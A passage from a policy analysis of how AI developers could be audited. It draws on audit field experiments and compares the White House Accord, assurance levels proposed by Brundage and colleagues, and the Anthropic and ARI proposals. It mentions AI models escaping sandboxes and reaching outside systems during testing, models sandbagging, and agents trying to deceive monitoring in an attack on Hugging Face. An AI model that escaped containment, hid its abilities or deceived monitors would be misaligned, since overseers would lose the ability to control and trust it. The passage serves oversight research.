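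*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities facing their second or later audit with those facing their first. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, by 20%.

Corruption also fell in neighbouring towns that had local media. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in municipalities with their own AM radio station. Avis and colleagues think mayors heard about the audits and concluded that their own risk was higher than they had believed. Publishing a review could therefore improve safety practices at companies the reviewer never visits, which is an argument against the confidentiality that bank examiners and INPO prefer.

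The researchers attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal costs. That figure depends on their model of how mayors and voters behave, but it fits a separate experiment they describe. In 2009, the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as incorrectly completed documents or badly stored food. The disclosure model predicts this if mismanagement is mostly accidental, because a mayor who doesn't know about a problem cannot decide to stop it. The Brazilian results support investigative audits as a deterrent to deliberate wrongdoing. A careless but honest developer would probably gain more from an inspector who explains what is wrong and returns to see whether it has improved.

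### Cooperation without punishment

None of these experiments compared friendly advice with enforcement. Brad Hammock, a lawyer for employers, was unimpressed by the evidence on workplace inspections in *The evidence is in*, a trade press article, because enforcement is supposed to reduce injuries. It would be more useful to know whether a visit without the threat of a penalty reduces them as much.

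Levine told Congress that the California study could not answer this because it did not cover advisory visits or voluntary programmes. Researchers have studied both advisory and enforcement visits in Washington State, but Levine said that none of the earlier research on OSHA inspections, including a 2003 study there, was randomised. Employers who ask for advice may already care more about safety than those who wait for an inspector.

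Voluntary programmes have an even more misleading record. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems, require a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Members' injury rates are far below the averages for their industries, but this does not by itself show that the programmes reduce injuries.

Levine imagined that 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join the programme. Every member will therefore appear to have improved after adopting the methods.

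It is easy to make the same mistake with voluntary reviews of AI developers. A company that expects a bad report has more reason to decline a METR review, or to drop out, than one that expects a good report. Good results among the companies that remain would therefore be weak evidence that the reviews made them safer.

These experiments therefore support responsive regulation only indirectly. The threat of an audit worked in Indonesia and Brazil, and the Gujarat plants cut their pollution where penalties were severe, which supports having a forceful measure at the top of the pyramid. But the experiments did not test whether starting with persuasion works better than starting with a fine.

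### Applying the results to AI developers

There are too few AI developers for an experiment like these to compare them with one another. If a government picked three of six leading developers at random for inspection, those three would have the three best safety records one time in twenty even if inspection did nothing. A more realistic result, in which the two groups' records overlapped, would be nearly impossible to interpret. The companies also hire each other's staff and read each other's reports, so inspecting one would probably affect the rest.

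Researchers could randomise within a company instead. In the invented example of the sandbox escapes, a second team could re-examine a random fifth of the test runs the evaluators had examined, as the engineers did in Gujarat. An inspector could stage escapes in randomly chosen test environments and see whether those environments improved more than the others by the next quarter. These experiments would measure the quality of particular checks but could not show whether the company as a whole was less likely to cause a disaster.

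The experiments also had outcomes that were common and easy to count. Workplace injuries are frequent enough that a 9% fall can be detected across hundreds of workplaces, but a 9% fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe could not be detected. Developers do have more frequent problems, such as missed alerts and unauthorised network access, but fixing those might do little to reduce the rarer dangers.

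Researchers in the field experiments could also get data without relying on the reviewed organisation's account. They used insurance claims in California, engineers' readings in Gujarat and road samples in Indonesia. An AI developer, by contrast, usually owns the logs that would show whether a review had worked.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder as well. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but very few organisations have METR's experience of working inside AI companies. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. AI evaluators would also need longer assignments, which would give them more time to become friendly with the company.

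The largest gap in this evidence concerns novel risks. Auditors in Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and those in Indonesia knew what a proper receipt looked like. Evaluators of AI developers may have to recognise a danger that nobody has described before, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse failed to do with the rust in the air filters. Random assignment and central payment might make evaluators more willing to report such a danger once they understood it. A bonus for matching the back-checks would not help them discover it, because the back-checkers could easily miss it too.

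## The White House Accord and proposals for auditing AI developers

Companies and governments are already deciding how to audit AI developers, without an experiment like Gujarat's to guide them. In the United States, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have each proposed something more demanding.

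### Four layers and no legal force

President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The one-page text sets out four layers of control:

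1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes what they find.

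The third layer is better designed than much earlier outside testing because it covers the company's controls as well as its models. In the hypothetical sandbox-escape example, the auditor would have to test the monitor.

But nothing obliges a company to let the auditor do so. The National Law Review pointed out that the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks objected to "believe" and "should" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. That committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable,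 and its lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can prove a company has broken such a promise.

On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
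| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee for a compliance review |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so each company may be able to write its own.

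The new commitments are specific enough that breaking one could have legal consequences. California is already suing OpenAI, partly over public assurances that the state considers misleading. A signatory that advertised an audit but kept the auditor away from its riskiest systems might face a similar claim if a state attorney general found out.

### What the Accord leaves open

The signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor. Professional auditing firms, which have a commercial interest in the definition, have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment through reviews of very different rigor. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited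 AI assurance, so formal qualifications could help it win business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor openly acknowledges this motive, arguing that rules would also protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both are probably right about the problem, but a rule based on accreditation could favor firms like theirs over METR, which has much more experience inside AI companies.

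Politics could also keep METR and similar groups out. Trump administration officials had been suspicious of the evaluators best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that these ties had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump.

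The Accord also leaves companies to choose and pay their own auditors. Gujarat had the same arrangement before its reform, and many auditors there reported false readings. A signatory could replace an auditor who found too many problems.

An unfavorable report would go to the board committee, which has no set duty to act on it or publish it. The company could announce that it had passed. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that the law would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

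OpenAI is the only signatory known to have named outside reviewers in connection with the Accord. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts its agreements with four assessors toward its commitment, though none of the four has a mandate to review all of the company's safety controls. Anthropic could reasonably count METR's embedded team toward its own commitment.

A developer that wanted to resist oversight could therefore easily comply with the Accord. It could hire a friendly firm for a narrow test, keep the report private and truthfully say that an external auditor had assessed its controls.

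### Four levels of assurance

The four "assurance levels" proposed by Brundage and colleagues would let readers tell a narrow test from a thorough audit. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do such audits.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors take on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system over a remote connection, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Possible already |
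| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, incident records and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | By mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Every model, process and decision, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
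| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and short-notice visits | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, with some of the system's safeguards switched off, and interview a few key staff about who is responsible for what. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding goes out of date quickly because the company can change the system. People in some other professions would not call this work an audit.

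Second-level auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They compare the company's release decisions with its written policy, check whether the model is "sandbagging", or hiding what it can do, and use a statistical signature to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. In the sandbox example, they would probably notice the unmonitored test environments if their sample included them, but they could easily miss a fifteenth escape that managers had deliberately removed from the records.

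At the third level, auditors can look at anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. The company can't pay them directly, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. Audits at this level should expose even large undisclosed training runs. But Brundage and colleagues write that very skeptical readers, who expect the company to take every chance to cheat, would not rely on these audits when the stakes are very high.

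The fourth level is the first intended to withstand someone determined to deceive the auditors, though a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. It is based on methods for verifying arms control treaties and might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China. Auditors would verify the computer chips themselves, destroying a few to look for tampering. Government would probably have to take part.

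No developer can buy a fourth-level audit today. The dates in the table were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have not mentioned tamper-evident logs or surprise inspections in the terms they have announced for their evaluators.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the most advanced developers. This is realistic, but auditors would then assume that the most powerful companies are not actively lying. Someone would need legal powers to guard against lying in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues do want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", like the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, but its main job would be to discipline careless auditors.

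### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving government power over AI developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they can fly. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three.

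Each company would also have to start engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models, and have a right to "reasonable responses" to relevant questions. It would then publish a review, which could criticise the company's conduct during the process but could not reveal confidential information. This restriction looks broad enough to cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report, so readers might still be unable to check the evidence.

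Anthropic is less definite about enforcement and offers lawmakers several options. Under one, a government agency could act whenever an evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. The agency could seek fines or stop the company from deploying further models until the company fixed the problem. It could therefore block the next release of a developer that answered its evaluator with blog posts and redacted messages, even if nobody had shown that the developer's models were dangerous.

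The agency would still get most of its information from the company, the evaluator and whistleblowers. It could demand detailed security documents, but the framework gives it no general power to search a developer's records. Civil penalties for material misrepresentation would help only if someone discovered it.

The duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Developers would have 15 days to report a loss of control that caused death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened a month after Anthropic published the framework, injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents' attempts to deceive its monitoring counted as evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

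Anthropic would have to obey these rules itself, which makes the proposal more credible. It already publishes risk reports and invites outside reviews of them, so it might have less to change than its rivals.

### ARI's proposal

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, proposes that government do the examining first because, in its view, no healthy market of private evaluators exists yet. The rules would cover companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. One government team would test their models, and another, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams for the largest banks, would examine their safety practices.

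Private evaluators could join later, in any area where the government certified that there were enough qualified ones. At first, a government team and an evaluator chosen by the developer would both examine each type of risk. In the final phase, the developer would choose one private evaluator and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat. The government would always do some examinations itself, and only the government could decide whether a company's safety framework was good enough.

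ARI's proposal addresses resistance more thoroughly than Anthropic's. An incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra examination. In an emergency, named senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Because the power covers internal use, officials could act on a research model that the company never intended to sell, while the European Commission may be unable to do so.

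Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that disagreed with the government about whether a safeguard was adequate would also have to stop further development or deployment until they settled the matter. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, FirstEnergy kept its reactor running while it argued with the NRC. ARI's rule would make delay hurt the developer, giving it a strong reason to produce its records quickly. But a mistaken examiner could stop valuable work for weeks, so the rule would need a fast appeal.

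ARI would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records, but not a truthful disclosure by itself. This makes honesty less risky for companies, which seems important given the disclosure model. Compliance would still give a company no immunity, so anyone with a claim under other laws could use its disclosures against it.

| | Accord | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Outside auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | Government, later with private evaluators |
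| Who chooses | The company | Usually the company, with random assignment possible in high-stakes cases | Government at first, then partly the company |
| Who pays | Unspecified | Public or pooled money suggested | Developers, with private evaluators' fees going through a fund run by the regulator |
| Required publication | None | The evaluator's review | Safety frameworks and risk reports, but no stated rule for examiners' findings |
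| If access is too limited | No consequence | Possible fine or ban on new deployments | Statutory penalties, mostly unspecified |

Neither proposal is law. On 2 June, OpenAI published its own federal blueprint, which would build on recent and pending state laws, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A bipartisan House draft would have required a form of outside audit, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California has moved faster. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) describes two bills on standards for independent assessors, and The News International reports that the state passed a law on audit standards in September.

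### Objections and replies

Almost everyone who has proposed an audit scheme worries about regulatory capture. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. ARI would limit how much of an evaluator's income could come from one developer, rotate both private and government teams, and restrict staff moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These precautions are sensible, but bank examiners with secure public funding still waited too long to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

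Government examiners could also come to serve the president's interests, and an administration might block a critic's model while approving a friend's. Anthropic suggests limiting the agency to a short list of violations, requiring it to go to court for any penalty, and holding equally capable models to the same standard. ARI replies that the danger already exists, because the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on criteria it has not specified. Clear rules would at least give a company a basis for appeal, but they would not protect the examiners from dismissal, as the fired inspectors general found.

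Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large developers. Brundage and colleagues guess that a second-level audit would cost about $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum in Anthropic's revenue test. Staff time and delayed releases would probably cost more than the auditor's fee. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, but both proposals exempt them.

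The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and METR, which already works with two of them, is a small organisation. Anthropic suggests publicly funding new evaluators. ARI wants special hiring and pay rules, perhaps like those of a national laboratory, so that government can compete for staff. Either could work over several years, but neither would produce experienced examiners in six months. Rotating examiners between companies makes the shortage worse, because with each move they lose the use of much of what they learned about the last company. Government-first examination may still be the better starting point, since a new agency could hire people without asking the companies' permission.

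Auditors who see model weights or training methods could leak them, lose them to theft or carry ideas to a rival. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Auditors of AI developers could work on company premises, use monitored devices and split sensitive material among themselves so that no one auditor sees all of it. They could also run tests inside secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the company. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.
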